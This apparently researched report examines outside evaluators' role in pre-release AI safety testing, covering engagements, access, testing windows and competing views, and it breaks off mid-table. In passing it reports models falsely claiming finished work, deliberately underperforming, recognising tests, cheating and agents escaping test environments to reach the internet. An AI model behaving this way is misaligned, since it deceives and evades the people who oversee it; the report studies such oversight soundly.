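# What outside testers add to AI developers' own pre-release safety testing

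## Who tests AI models before release, and what counts as added value

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before they release it. They check, for example, whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it lies to its users. Since 2022 some developers have also let outside testers examine unreleased models. An outside tester is any organisation, private or governmental, that did not build the model. The developer already has expert staff and knows the model best, so the value of outside testing depends on what outsiders find or bring about that the developer would have missed or not done.

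### What developers test themselves

An internal evaluation team consists of a developer's own staff who test its models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. OpenAI's team follows a written policy, the Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the High threshold in biology, for example, OpenAI releases it with matching safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop users from getting harmful help.

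Developers report this work in a system card, a document they publish with a model to describe their tests and safety decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), for a coding model, illustrates the work involved. Staff gave the model security puzzles to solve on a Linux machine with hacking tools. In emulated company networks, it had to plan an attack and chain several break-ins together. Staff also asked it to explain 20 engineering problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviewed the evidence and recommended that OpenAI not classify the model as High in cybersecurity.

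By July 2026 OpenAI had added a simulated release to its testing. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that staff took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and counted the replies that broke policy. They forecast, for instance, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break the harassment rules. They also spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automatic search for universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Outsiders could not easily repeat much of this, since it depends on private user traffic, internal engineering records and a great deal of computing power.

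Most of the hacking and biology tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do when it tries. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives. The two types of evaluation go wrong in different ways, so it matters which one a tester ran.

Capability evaluations tend to underestimate what a model can do. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the tester may have prompted it badly. Elicitation is the work of prompting, equipping or training a model so that a test shows its real ability. Refusals can also hide ability, so developers sometimes supply a safeguard-free version, with no refusals or filters (METR, a nonprofit tester, calls one such version "railfree").

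In a propensity test, a model may behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily recognise METR's tasks as tests. METR ran the model ten times through each of three invented scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, leak information or let an executive die, and it never took the harmful action. This is mildly reassuring, but even if the model didn't suspect a test, thirty runs without a harmful action are statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly one in ten.

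The two kinds of test can also be hard to separate. When METR measured the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended so heavily on how it counted the model's cheating that METR (2026) would not endorse any single figure.

### The outside testers

METR began as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, and became a separate organisation at the end of 2023. It specialises in autonomy, meaning how long and difficult a task an AI agent can finish alone, and whether developers could lose control of such agents. Donations provide most of its funding. It accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses a large amount of free model access from them. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

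Apollo Research was founded in mid-2023, according to its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024). It focuses on scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding them from the people in charge of it. It received early funding through a foundation grant, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social mission, and that a separate team would build products for monitoring AI agents.

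The UK government launched the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. AISI tests models for chemical and biological misuse, hacking and autonomy, checks how strong their safeguards are, and can draw on the state's knowledge of national-security threats. In *Our First Year*, its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, report that it tested 16 models that year and stress that the results are not "government safety certificates."

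The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, focuses on national security. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. Its budget is small, at $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year according to Almeida's *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (2026). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated its earlier ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that these agreements cover tests before and after release. A month later the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

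A few firms test in narrower areas, such as Irregular on hacking and SecureBio on biology. None of these bodies is wholly independent of the others or of the companies. AISI, for example, helps fund METR. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside testers generally depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. It argues for a much stronger system of outside audits, and its authors include METR and Apollo staff, so they are not disinterested either.

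### One engagement, step by step

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and recorded the date of each step. The test began with a standard non-disclosure agreement, under which OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. According to METR (2026), only the METR researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

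On 4 November OpenAI gave METR access to an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, which may differ from the version released. The next day it added access to the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. METR sent OpenAI a list of questions, asking whether training had given the model any reason to hide its reasoning, and whether OpenAI knew of evidence against METR's results or of tools that would make the model perform much better. OpenAI provided a newer checkpoint on 7 November and answered the most important questions on 10 November. On 11 November it told METR to treat the newer checkpoint as final, but the next day it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally run its tests again.

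METR tested the model through an API, which let its software send requests and receive replies while the model stayed on OpenAI's computers. It gave the model software tasks with estimates of how long a skilled person would need, mostly from people who had done them, and then fitted a curve of success against task length. The model's time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR judged this in line with the existing trend, projected the trend six months ahead, and concluded that models on that path would pose a low risk of automating AI research or surviving on their own outside human control. The argument relied on OpenAI's answers, which METR summarised in its report but did not verify.

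METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, two days after the warning about the bug. OpenAI summarized the findings in the system card, beside passages on tests by Apollo and Irregular, and published the card on 18 November to accompany the release. METR published its own report the next day.

Other engagements are similar, but the testing varies. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets out a tiered plan that starts with quick automated tests. If those results look worrying, experts probe the model by hand. In the most serious cases, testers run controlled studies of whether people do harmful tasks better with the model's help.

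### From GPT-4 to routine testing

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by the blogger miclchen. The ARC team that later became METR tested several early versions but could not fine-tune them (train them further on chosen tasks). It also did not have access to the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need both fine-tuning and the final version before anyone could reach a reliable judgment.

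METR later played down its tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, describing them in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* as "informal pilots" or research collaborations. METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform a release.

Outside testing then lagged behind developers' promises. According to government statements and press reports after the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, developers had agreed to let AISI test models before release. By the spring of 2024, the only publicly known case was a limited one at Google DeepMind. That May, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. But the dated list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* shows no evaluations in partnership with a developer between March 2023 (GPT-4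 and Claude) and August 2024 (GPT-4o). GPT-4o had by then been on the market for nearly three months.

Outside testing increased that autumn. METR reported on OpenAI's o1-preview on the day of its launch, Apollo Research tested o1, and the UK and US institutes ran joint tests. In 2025 METR published six reports on work with OpenAI or Anthropic, and Apollo says it ran evaluations for "all major labs" that year. So outside testing had become routine, but only for a few testers at a few companies. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators still had no more access than an ordinary user, taking part was voluntary, and public reporting was sparse.

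In 2026, some testers shifted their focus from models to the companies that build them. METR increasingly reviews risk reports, in which a developer argues that the risk from its models is at a stated level. In November, Apollo Research announced a four-month pilot at OpenAI with six evaluators. The pilot is an attempt at embedded assessment, in which outsiders have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

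### What counts as a contribution

Testers make broad claims about their own usefulness. AISI mentions verifying companies' claims, helping developers improve their safeguards, advancing the science of testing and preparing governments. These may all be real benefits, but it is hard to tell from them what would have been different without the tester. Separating five kinds of contribution makes this easier to judge.

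1. A new finding. The tester learns something about the model or its safeguards that the developer did not know. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR reported several novel vulnerabilities.
2. Corroboration. The tester reaches the developer's result independently. This is worth most when the methods differ and the tester had a real chance of disagreeing.
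3. A correction to the developer's reasoning. This may need no new test at all. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects to the argument Anthropic made: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."
4. A changed decision. The developer does something because of the tester that it would not have done otherwise.
5. Public credibility. People outside the company get better grounds for believing, or doubting, what it says about safety. Nothing need change at the developer, but the tester must be free to publish bad news.

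The changes developers make also differ in depth. The shallowest are edits to the wording of a system card or risk report. Repairing the safeguards or training the model further goes deeper, and revising a risk conclusion goes deeper still, because the company then takes a different view of how dangerous its model is. The deepest change is to delay, restrict or cancel the release, which can reduce the company's revenue and its lead over competitors. Depth is only a rough guide to importance, since a repaired filter might prevent more harm than a revised risk conclusion.

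A counterfactual contribution is something learned or done because of the outside tester that would not have been otherwise. Four questions help to establish one:

- Was the finding new to the developer?
- Did the developer act on it?
- Would it have acted anyway?
- What public evidence shows this?

The third is usually the hardest. Brundage and colleagues write that AISI and CAISI identified safety issues that developers fixed before release. This shows that the developers acted, but not whether their own staff would have found the same problems while testing the same models in the same weeks.

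The best evidence of what a reviewer added is the developer's text before and after the review, along with the reviewer's comments on the first version. Something close to this exists for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed a version dated 11 February and then a revised version it received on 3 March. Usually the only evidence is a sentence or two in the developer's own system card.

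The gaps in the record could make outside testing look either less or more useful than it is. Confidentiality hides some real contributions, and AISI cannot publish all its results because some are sensitive. But companies have an interest in presenting their outside testers as rigorous and satisfied. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that a developer who expects an independent review may build better safeguards in advance, which is plausible but very hard to check because the effect may leave no trace.

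The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max tests show that these questions can have different answers even for a single model. METR's result corroborated OpenAI's own tests, which had also put the model below High for self-improvement, and OpenAI confirmed that the result matched expectations. METR's result also added some public credibility, though less than it would have if OpenAI had held no right of approval.

Irregular's result is harder to classify. Irregular found the model's hacking skills similar to or slightly worse than those of the older GPT-5, which solved 11 of 17 medium challenges to the new model's 9. OpenAI, however, called the new model the most cyber-capable it had deployed. Irregular had not had time to experiment much with compaction, a feature that lets the model keep working after its context window fills up, while OpenAI's staff had used it fully. Both placed the model below the High level,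 but OpenAI's measurement was better, and the Safety Advisory Group recommended that OpenAI continue to make sure outside tests bring out a model's full abilities.

Apollo has the strongest case for having found something new. On certain tasks, it saw the model falsely report work as finished, or deliberately underperform, more often than GPT-5 had. OpenAI published this in the system card but did not say whether its own team had already noticed it or whether anyone changed the model's training in response.

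## Four views of what outside testers add

People who disagree about what outside testers are for would interpret Apollo's result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max differently. Some would count it as a discovery. Others care less about whether OpenAI already knew than about having someone outside OpenAI do the measuring. A sceptic would point out that OpenAI released the model anyway. Others would rather have Apollo's staff study how OpenAI trains, uses and monitors its models than test one shortly before launch.

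Few people hold only one of these views. Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to discover problems, verify claims and examine whole companies, but they also list many of the faults that sceptics complain about. METR tests models before release but argues that outside scrutiny concentrates too much on release.

### Outsiders find what insiders miss

People who build a model and then design its tests tend to share assumptions about where it might go wrong. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep doubts to themselves and talk each other out of warnings. Someone from another organisation hasn't absorbed the same assumptions and will probably test the model differently, and two methods with different weaknesses are less likely to miss the same fault. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out the shared position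 of an association of AI developers, distinguishes repeating a developer's tests from "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders choose their own methods.

Some expertise is also hard to hire. A company can recruit biologists and hackers more easily than people with access to state secrets. The Forum concedes that outsiders may help most in highly specialised or classified areas, where a company may lack the data or the knowledge. AISI is the obvious example, because it works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies.

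Outside testers also have no product to launch. A developer is trying to make its model more capable, release it quickly and stay ahead of competitors, while also deciding whether the model is too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest and say it puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. An outside tester may have tested several companies' models, so it can notice when one behaves unusually and share good safety practices between companies.

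If these premises hold, outside testers will find some dangerous abilities and habits that developers would miss, and developers will release safer models as a result. Developers accept at least part of this argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 says the company hired Apollo to "reduce the risk of blind spots in our own assessment." OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also mentions blind spots, and says outside assessment protects against "self-confirmation."

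The UK government goes further, stating in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) that the institute's findings help companies to strengthen their safeguards and make "risk-aware deployment decisions." This claim covers every step the argument needs, from discovery to repair to decision. But the factsheet gives no example of this happening, and the government is describing its own institute. Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements give reasons for hiring testers but no evidence that the testers found anything.

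The claim that outsiders have no stake is also too simple. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, separates "second parties," who work under contract to the developer, from third parties, who are independent of it. Third parties form a much larger pool, bring a wider range of perspectives and can react quickly to new problems. Most organisations that test unreleased models are closer to second parties. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. Even unpaid testers usually want access to the next model. That interest is weaker than the developer's interest in a launch, but it could still affect how hard they push.

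### A developer's claim needs a check even when it is true

Many people would want outside testers even if they never found anything new, because a developer's own statement that its model is safe is hard for anyone else to rely on. Governments, customers and insurers cannot see most of the evidence, the developer gains if they believe the statement, and a careless company can make the same statement as a careful one.

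More openness would help only up to a point. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies are right to keep many details secret, since some would help attackers, and that other details need an expert to interpret them. They conclude that qualified outsiders should examine the confidential evidence and report whether the company's claims are true. They define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation as measuring the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. A tester can therefore verify a claim properly without learning anything new about the model.

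The argument is also economic. If buyers can't tell which safety claims are true, responsible developers pay for precautions that their competitors can skip while making the same promises. Credible checks would let careful companies benefit from their precautions. Hospitals and ministries would also not have to assess models themselves, which few of them could do well.

Brundage and colleagues draw warnings from other industries. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a case of too much self-certification, and the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as illustrations of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Enron and Wirecard did have outside auditors, so the examples support outside checking only if the checker can disagree without risking much of its income.

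There are several ways to check a claim. The Frontier Model Forum describes three:

- Outsiders can rerun the developer's tests, which is most useful when a model falls just short of a danger threshold. Reruns can expose coding errors, biased scoring or a result that depends on the exact wording of a prompt.
- They can review the design of the tests and ask, for instance, whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only to solve puzzles. A review of this kind won't catch a bug in the test software.
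- They can go through the whole argument from the test results to the decision to release, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

All of these depend on what the developer lets the tester see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that better access reduces both false negatives, where a test misses a real danger, and false positives, where it reports a danger that isn't there. Better access also makes the developer's own results easier to check. A tester who keeps access to the same version of a model can repeat the developer's tests, which makes it harder for the developer to publish only its most favourable runs. A tester who knows whether the developer tested a specially trained version can interpret the score.

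This sets a higher standard than current practice meets. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and place the best existing work at the lowest, where the outsider still relies heavily on information from the company, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two.

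### As practised, outside tests add little

In the spring of 2024, critics could point out that developers gave almost no outside testers access. That criticism no longer applies to OpenAI or Anthropic, and critics now question what testers can achieve once they have access. Most of the people whose points they draw on support outside testing but dislike its current form, and some of the best points come from developers and testers themselves.

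Developers have more people, computing power and time with the model than outside testers do, and far more data about how customers use it. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and train further, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a criminal could make it with more training. According to OpenAI, the experiments needed infrastructure and skills "not commonly available outside of major AI labs," so it asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than run their own tests. This was probably a sensible use of the reviewers, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response to their advice. But without that infrastructure and those skills, outsiders could not have measured the model's worst-case risk independently.

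A test's weakness matters most when the test finds nothing. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and uses a test that never gives a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 4% if the test would reveal the ability nine times out of ten, but only to about 24% if it would reveal it one time in four. In general, a prior chance p falls to p(1 − d)/(1 − pd), where d is the probability that the test reveals an ability the model has. Short testing periods and limited access lower d, and the tester usually has only a rough idea of its value.

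Tests also go out of date. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would. A model can pass such a test and still cause problems when it works for hours as an agent using software tools.

The developer decides what to do next, whatever the outside tests show. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise in their safety policies to use outside evaluations "as appropriate," and OpenAI promises to do so "when available and feasible." The Frontier Model Forum writes that outside assessments complement internal processes "but do not replace" them. None of these statements gives testers the power to delay a release. Developers also sometimes say that outside testers told them little new. Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings about an early version of Claude Opus 4 "largely mirrored"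 its own observations.

Testers also need developers' cooperation, which gives them a reason to be accommodating. In 2026 METR ran a joint risk assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, from which each company could withdraw without the public learning of it. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its working relationships with the companies affected its design of the project and some of its judgments. It stands by its conclusions, but it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor very relevant to them. A reader commented below the post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

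Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) made a harsher complaint in a September letter to OpenAI about a review by METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Citing *The New York Times*, the office accused the company of dictating the review's terms and limiting the reviewers to a single week of data. The review concerned a security incident rather than a release, but the reviewers depended on OpenAI for access in the same way.

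Together, these premises suggest that developers rarely learn much from outside tests and rarely change what they do because of them. The tests may also do harm if the public mistakes a thin check for a thorough one. Brundage and colleagues, who are far from sceptics, warn that auditing could turn into "compliance theater."

The argument is strong when testers find no problems but weaker when they find one. A small team with few days and little computing power can still try something a large team never thought of, and one clear example of bad behaviour is informative even if the test was limited. The arithmetic above applies equally to developers' own tests. Developers' greater resources make them less likely to miss something, but don't reduce groupthink or the pressure to launch.

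### Outsiders should examine the developer

METR's January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that AI differs from cars and toys, which regulators test before sale because the danger comes when customers use them. Thieves can steal a model that the company never released, and employees can misuse it. An AI agent that the company uses for its own research could pursue goals that nobody intended, perhaps sabotaging experiments or copying itself to other computers. A test just before public release comes too late to prevent any of this, and if the model passes, its public release may distract attention from what the company was already doing with it.

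METR then changed its own work to match. It announced a plan in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) to assess each company "as an entity" at regular intervals, and the joint assessment in early 2026 was the first attempt. METR judged in its *Progress Report* (2026) that periodic assessment of a company looked "much more promising" for risks from misaligned AI than assessing one model at release.

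*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. It notes that most outside testers work through an API. They can learn a good deal about the model, but not whether the company monitors its internal agents properly, what those agents have permission to do, or whether staff respond to alarms. Failures of monitoring and containment at developers have already let agents escape restricted environments and reach the internet. The paper recommends continuous embedded assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

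Continuous testing matters because companies keep updating the model, connecting it to new tools and altering the filters around it after the tests end. Brundage and colleagues write that a conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks," and they want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

There is also a shortage of people who can do this work. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes a METR insider who calls independent organisations "woefully under-resourced" and describes a struggle to build benchmarks fast enough and to carry out all the assessments that companies and governments request. The insider says the same of developers' own safety teams. This shortage makes the choice of task important, because companies now release models often and testing the latest one leaves less time for a company's monitoring system.

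This argument about priorities depends on which risks worry you most. Someone who fears that customers will use a model for crime or terrorism has good reason to want it tested before release. METR accepts this, and the January 2025 post calls testing before release "likely a necessary measure." METR's *Updates* show that it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release as recently as September 2026. METR says it does such work partly to learn about the models and partly to pilot arrangements between developers and outside evaluators.

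Testers would depend on the company at least as much if they worked inside it. Somebody who works in a developer's offices for months needs more continuing cooperation from the developer than somebody who tests a model from elsewhere for two weeks.

### Why developers limit access

All four views imply that testers should see more than they usually do. Developers have several reasons for refusing to show them more, some better than others.

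Security is the most serious concern. A model without safeguards will help a malicious tester with a cyberattack. A tester who studies a model's filters learns how to get around them, and could leak that knowledge. Outside organisations are also targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access only to public models, and had later probed its infrastructure. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. OpenAI reported that models had reached the internet during hacking tests that were meant to be cut off from it, because Irregular had set up the tests incorrectly.

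Developers make such mistakes too. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test that OpenAI itself was running. Outsiders add more places where something can go wrong, but they aren't obviously more careless than the companies. They can also take precautions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that its staff log in with phishing-resistant authentication, most services accept only approved devices, and researchers can read transcripts only from models they have permission to study.

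Trade secrets are a subtler problem, because ordinary-looking technical access can reveal a lot. Some testers want log-probabilities, the model's numerical estimates of how likely each possible next word is, but researchers have shown that these can reveal details of a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues also warn that an evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. That breadth of experience also makes such evaluators useful, so a company can't get the benefit without accepting some of the risk.

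Outside tests take up staff time as well. Engineers have to set up secure access and keep the right version running, and somebody has to answer the testers' questions. The employees who know most about a new model are likely to be busy just before it launches. Longer tests can also delay the release. And a company may fear that outsiders working inside it will uncover improprieties that damage its reputation or expose it to legal action, a worry mentioned in the GovAI paper.

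Other industries already use partial solutions to many of these problems. Companies can give testers temporary accounts or let them read sensitive documents in a supervised room. They can let testers run certain analyses of a model's internals through an API without handing over the model. Standard contracts and a dedicated liaison would save time. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably deal with the security and staffing problems, and that the benefits of wider access might then outweigh the drawbacks.

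Delay is harder to eliminate. If a test takes three weeks, the company must either wait or let testers begin on an earlier checkpoint. Testers who begin early have more chance of influencing the model while its developers can still fix it, but their findings may not apply to the version that customers get.

The contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders often cannot tell which of these reasons decided a particular case. They may not know, for example, whether a company refused access to protect its secrets or to avoid embarrassment. As a modest remedy, the GovAI paper suggests that developers should give evaluators any relevant information they request or tell them the specific reason for withholding it.

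### Where the views part

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that developers' own tests are enough, or that outside testing already works as well as it should. The disagreements concern five points, and outside testing can do well on one and badly on another. For example, if a tester found a serious new fault and the developer quietly repaired it, the model would be safer, but the public would have no better grounds for trust.

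1. Can short tests be informative? A few days may be enough to catch behaviour that a model shows often. They are rarely enough to establish that a rare or well-hidden behaviour is absent. People who value discovery tend to think of the first case, and sceptics of the second.

2. Are the findings new? This is crucial if the purpose is discovery and nearly irrelevant if it is verification. The developer is usually the only one who knows the answer, and it has some reason to suggest that its own staff had already noticed. A dated internal record from before the outside test would settle the matter, but companies seldom publish one.

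3. Do developers act on what they hear? The UK government says that they do. Sceptics reply that developers choose which advice to take, and would have made many of the same changes anyway. Repairs to a filter are easier to document than changes to a risk conclusion or a launch date, so the public record may favour small changes over large ones.

4. Can the public trust what testers report? Verification fails without this, however good the testing was. OpenAI says that it uses its right of approval to check confidentiality and accuracy. METR's agreements for its 2026 assessment of four companies gave them no right to approve the industry-wide report, although they could still remove confidential information about themselves.

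5. Is release the right moment to test? It is a natural one if the main danger comes from customers, though testers would need to arrive early enough for the developer to fix what they find. If the main danger comes from agents that the company has been using internally for weeks or months, then testers who arrive at release have missed the period they most needed to examine.

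## How much time and access outside testers get

Some published figures for how long a tester had with a model count the days the tester could use it, while others count the days its staff worked. According to miclchen, CAISI had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weak points). Developers and testers can also give different figures for the same test. OpenAI put METR's work on o3 and o4-mini at 15 days, while METR put it at three weeks. The time between first access and launch is an even less useful measure, because testers usually have to stop early enough to write up their results. METR, for example, finished testing o1-preview three days before OpenAI released it.

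### Documented testing windows

The table below lists testing windows whose length a developer or tester has published. The figures for Mythos 5.1 (METR (2026)) and Opus 5.5 (METR (2026)) come from METR's summaries, and the figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes from METR's detailed report. The others come from a list by miclchen, which quotes system cards and testers' reports. An AI model researched the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so it may contain small errors. A dash means these sources give no figure, and the last column is a rough conversion.

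| Model and release | Tester | Access | Work | Business days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | – | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | – | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | about 1 week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days or 3 weeks | 11–15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | up to 4 weeks | 3 weeks | 15–20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI, Apollo | under 1 week | – | under 5 |
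| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | – | 2 weeks | 9–10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | – | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | at least 2–3 days | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | – | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | – | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | – | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | – | 10 |
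| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | – | 10 |

Nine of these fourteen windows lasted six business days or less, but many other windows are missing from the table. It covers seven of the twelve evaluations that METR lists as done in partnership with developers. Miclchen's list has no METR window for GPT-4, GPT-4o or either report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (one of which also covers o1), and METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't state one. For Google DeepMind, miclchen found only that outside groups had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in 2024. The list has no entries for Meta or xAI. The missing windows could be shorter or longer than the published ones.

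Two recent standards suggest about four weeks for testing. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods." Developers can sign the code to show how they will meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum conditions in outside evaluations, states that testers of "substantially novel systems" often need at least 20 business days.

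Only METR's access to GPT-5 may have lasted the recommended 20 business days. It began on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before the launch, but METR shared its preliminary results on 1 August, and miclchen could not establish whether the access continued after that. METR's two windows in September 2026 were half the recommended length, and AISI had only three working days with Opus 4.6.

A short window doesn't automatically breach either standard, because both allow exceptions. Anthropic could argue, for example, that Mythos 5.1 was an update of Mythos 5 and not a substantially novel system. But that argument is harder to make because Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as advancing what AI can do.

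### What each kind of access makes possible

Even testers with plenty of time can learn little if the developer gives them too little access. In the most restricted kind of test, outsiders use the same interface as customers, with every refusal and filter in place. They can see how the product responds to users, but when the model refuses a question, they can't tell whether it could have answered. SecureBio had this problem when it compared an unreleased model with older ones on its biology tests. Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some datasets, so SecureBio had to correct their scores. Any such correction involves guessing how a model would have done on the questions it refused. Customer interfaces also limit how many requests a tester can send, which can make the sample too small.

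A version of a model without safeguards doesn't refuse testers' requests. OpenAI gave METR such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the final checkpoint and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold (the software that gives a model its task, runs its commands and returns the results). Testers who want to know whether the safeguards work also need the protected version, preferably with filters they can switch on and off one at a time. Anthropic says its outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

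Testers can often tell why a model failed a task by reading its raw chain of thought. The model may have lacked the ability, refused, or underperformed on purpose, and its final answer can look the same in all three cases. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI monitor that read GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically, and also caught many cases of cheating. METR's access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning was more awkward because it came without zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer keeps no copy of what the tester sends. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, and hopes to analyse the reasoning from all its main tests in future.

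Reading a model's reasoning helps only if training hasn't taught the model to disguise it. Testers cannot easily determine this through testing, so METR asks the developer. OpenAI answered that it had put no direct training pressure on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought. It also said that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work. A questionnaire like this takes little effort and covers things testers could not learn through any interface, but unverified answers are only as reliable as the developer is honest and informed about its own systems.

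Developers can also share internal documents and results. Charnock and colleagues divide this information into four types: training data, how the company deploys the model, its internal tests, and its safeguards. A tester who knows which hazardous topics were in the training data can guess where to look for dangerous abilities. A tester with the full transcripts of internal tests can check whether a low score reflects a weak model or a badly run test.

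For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who studies how AI affects the company's research. METR based its assessment primarily on this information and on earlier trends, supplemented by its own tests. METR could hardly have produced 212 benchmark scores in ten days, so it learned more than it would have from testing alone, but it also depended more on Anthropic.

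Testers who fine-tune a model on their own examples can bring out harmful abilities that prompting misses, which gives a more reliable estimate of the most the model can do. Such testing is especially important when customers can also fine-tune the model, and the AI Evaluator Forum recommends it in those cases.

Some testers would also like to study what happens inside the model. With log-probabilities, they can see how likely the model is to give a particular short answer instead of asking hundreds of times and counting. With activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it works, they can look for signs that it is lying or hiding an ability. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full access of this kind on a model that its developer keeps private.

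### Three proposed levels of access

To make it easier to describe what a tester received, Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
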